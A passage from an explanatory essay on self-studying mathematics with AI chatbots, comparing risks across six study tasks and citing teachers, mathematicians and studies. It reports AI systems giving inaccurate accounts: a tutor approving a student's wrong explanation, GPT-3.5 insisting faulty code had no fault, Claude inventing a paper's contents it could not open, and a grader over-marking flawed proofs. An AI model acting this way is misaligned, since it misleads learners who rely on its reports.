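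Students may keep trusting a tutor even after noticing its mistakes. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) asked computer science students about tutors they believed were human or AI. The students reported mistakes equally often for both and usually explained them away. One student had said that some code removed everything except text strings, when it removed the strings. The AI tutor marked this as correct, and the student discovered the error only when the tutor later gave model answers. In mathematics, a textbook's worked solutions could also reveal such errors.

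An older test with programming students shows what can happen without such an answer to compare. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a task designed to make GPT-3.5 fail. After several wrong attempts, the chatbot told one participant that the faulty code they were supposed to fix had no fault, and the participant closed the session. A reader stuck on a hard exercise could similarly come away believing that the exercise is wrong.

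Students may do better when a teacher asks them to look for errors. Kawski has had classes criticise ChatGPT's proofs since 2023, and finds students more willing to do this than to criticise each other. MrHonner, in *ChatGPT in Geometry Class*, gave school students a faulty proof that a rectangle's diagonals are equal, and reports that several immediately saw the danger in an argument that sounds correct until examined closely. Neither teacher gives numbers. These students also had classmates, a teacher and a reason to be suspicious. Someone studying alone usually has no classmates or teacher, and may have no reason to be suspicious either.

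### Six study tasks

The risk varies considerably with what a learner asks for. The last column of the table gives the basis for the advice.

| Task | Likely error | Possible cost | What to keep beside the chatbot | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a standard textbook | A real book at the wrong level | Weeks with an unsuitable book | A university reading list and the book's preface | Evidence for titles, inference for level |
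| Mapping prerequisites | Topics missing or badly ordered | Weeks of detours | The chapter order of a good textbook | Two users' experience |
| Finding the source of a lemma | Misattributed result | Days of searching, or a false lemma in a proof | The cited work itself | Evidence from mathematics |
| Surveying recent work | Missing papers and corrupted references | Repeating work that somebody has published | arXiv, zbMATH Open and a recent survey article | Evidence mostly from other fields |
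| Explaining a supplied page | One false step among true ones | Hours, or a lasting misunderstanding | The page and a second textbook | Anecdotes and inference |
| Checking an exercise | A fatal gap treated as a small one | A false sense of skill | A published solution | Evidence, but on AI-written proofs |

A chatbot is unlikely to invent the title of a famous textbook, so the bigger risk is that it recommends a book at the wrong level. Rudin's *Functional Analysis* is excellent, for example, but it opens with topological vector spaces, which many first courses leave until later. In *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), the MIT mathematician Pavel Etingof suggests telling the chatbot which books one has read and which courses one has taken. He offers this as advice from experience, not as a tested method, so it would still be wise to read the first ten pages and try two exercises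 before buying the book.

**Mapping prerequisites.** Gould found chatbots much worse at laying out a whole subject than at answering a specific question. Asked about graph neural networks, one chatbot listed many major topics in a haphazard order, and asking for more detail on any of them produced another list. The foundations were at the bottom, and sometimes missing from the list where the reader needed them, so Gould usually ran out of patience before reaching them.

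Gould, like many other mathematicians, doesn't think that people must learn mathematics strictly in order. A learner can pick up the words of a subject first and fill in the meaning later, but a good textbook's author has planned for that. Gould attributes the difficulty to chatbots lacking taste in selecting and ordering topics, and a beginner almost by definition lacks that taste too. Hu is far more enthusiastic about chatbots, but also thinks that human experts are better at suggesting a whole path through a subject. Both essays describe individual experience, and newer models may do better. A chatbot should be more useful for a narrower question, such as which chapters of a particular book a paper assumes.

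**Finding the source of a lemma.** A chatbot's references need the most checking for this task, for the reasons the First Proof referees and the theorem-search tests showed. The chatbot may also have trouble finding the most suitable source. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proofs, reports that leading models know the published literature well but struggle to locate sources such as private lecture notes, which experts often use. The "well-known" proof may well be written out in those notes.

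Lipshitz warned in July 2026 that Claude sometimes invented the contents of a paper it could not open, and Etingof gives a similar warning about paywalled papers. The reader therefore first needs to find out whether the chatbot has read the work or only descriptions of it. If the reader cannot open the work either, the lemma remains unchecked, however detailed the chatbot's account. A different source with a full proof is then more useful than the original reference.

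**Surveying recent work.** Details of recent papers were the least accurate in Rao and Callison-Burch's test, even with web search, but the reader can copy the correct ones from arXiv. Omissions are harder to deal with because a list doesn't show which papers are missing. A missing paper hardly matters to someone who wants a general impression of a field, but someone who thinks they have proved something new could waste months if that paper already contains the result.

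Lee searches daily to prevent that, although a newcomer learns less from a failed search than Lee does. Etingof recommends asking for the most closely related literature several times. A survey article's bibliography is a useful complement, since its author chose the papers and hopefully read them.

The best use of a chatbot for self-study is probably to explain a page the learner supplies, though this is an inference. The learner can check the explanation against the page, which gives a correct statement and, usually, a correct proof. Etingof suggests uploading the book, naming the page and asking for more detail on a particular proof. Sterling's student takes a greater risk by asking ChatGPT to reproduce the proof without the text. Even with the text, a chatbot may fill a gap with a false claim, so the learner should copy out any new step and try to justify it.

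Small examples help with this. According to *Explorable Proofs* (2026), which reviews research on how people read proofs, experts test assertions on examples while novices tend to reason in the abstract. Trying m = 3 and n = 7 exposes the swapped r and s at Carnegie Mellon. It helps to try more than one example, because with m = 3 and n = 5, r and s can both be 2, and swapping them changes nothing.

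The wording of the question matters too, if Karagila's experience is typical. A learner who doesn't understand a proof would do better to ask "Why does the third line follow from the second?" than "Where is the mistake?", which suggests that something is wrong. In *How to Read Mathematics?*, Schwer (2026) tells students to expect "hours per page" and several attempts spread over days. A learner who has spent one evening on a page is therefore not failing, and could reasonably try for a second evening before asking.

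A chatbot's approval of a solution to an exercise is useful but far from conclusive. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared experts' marks with those of ProofGrader, a grader built on OpenAI's o3. ProofGrader's mark was more than one point too high for 10.8% of the solutions and more than one point too low for 12.2%. When a proof depended on a false general claim, ProofGrader often treated the error as a missing explanation and gave partial credit, even though the whole method failed. The solutions came from AI models, so the rates may differ for students' work, and newer models should grade better.

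Chatbots reject some correct solutions as well as accepting some wrong ones, so a learner shouldn't abandon a solution just because a chatbot rejects it. A published solution is the best comparison. If the book has none, the learner can ask the chatbot to point to the first line that does not follow and explain why, and then decide whether the objection is right, which is also good practice at reading proofs.

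Trying the exercise first matters even more. Use of the Carnegie Mellon tool that required an attempt was not linked to lower exam scores, and the Turkish chatbot that gave hints did far less harm than the unrestricted one. Neither result proves that attempting the problem first made the difference, but doing so has no downside and is what mathematicians recommend. Etingof compares having AI solve one's set exercises to training for a marathon on a motorcycle. Lee uses ChatGPT Pro almost every day and lets it prove routine lemmas, but has mostly not used it on the questions Lee most wants to answer, because working on them is part of becoming a better mathematician.
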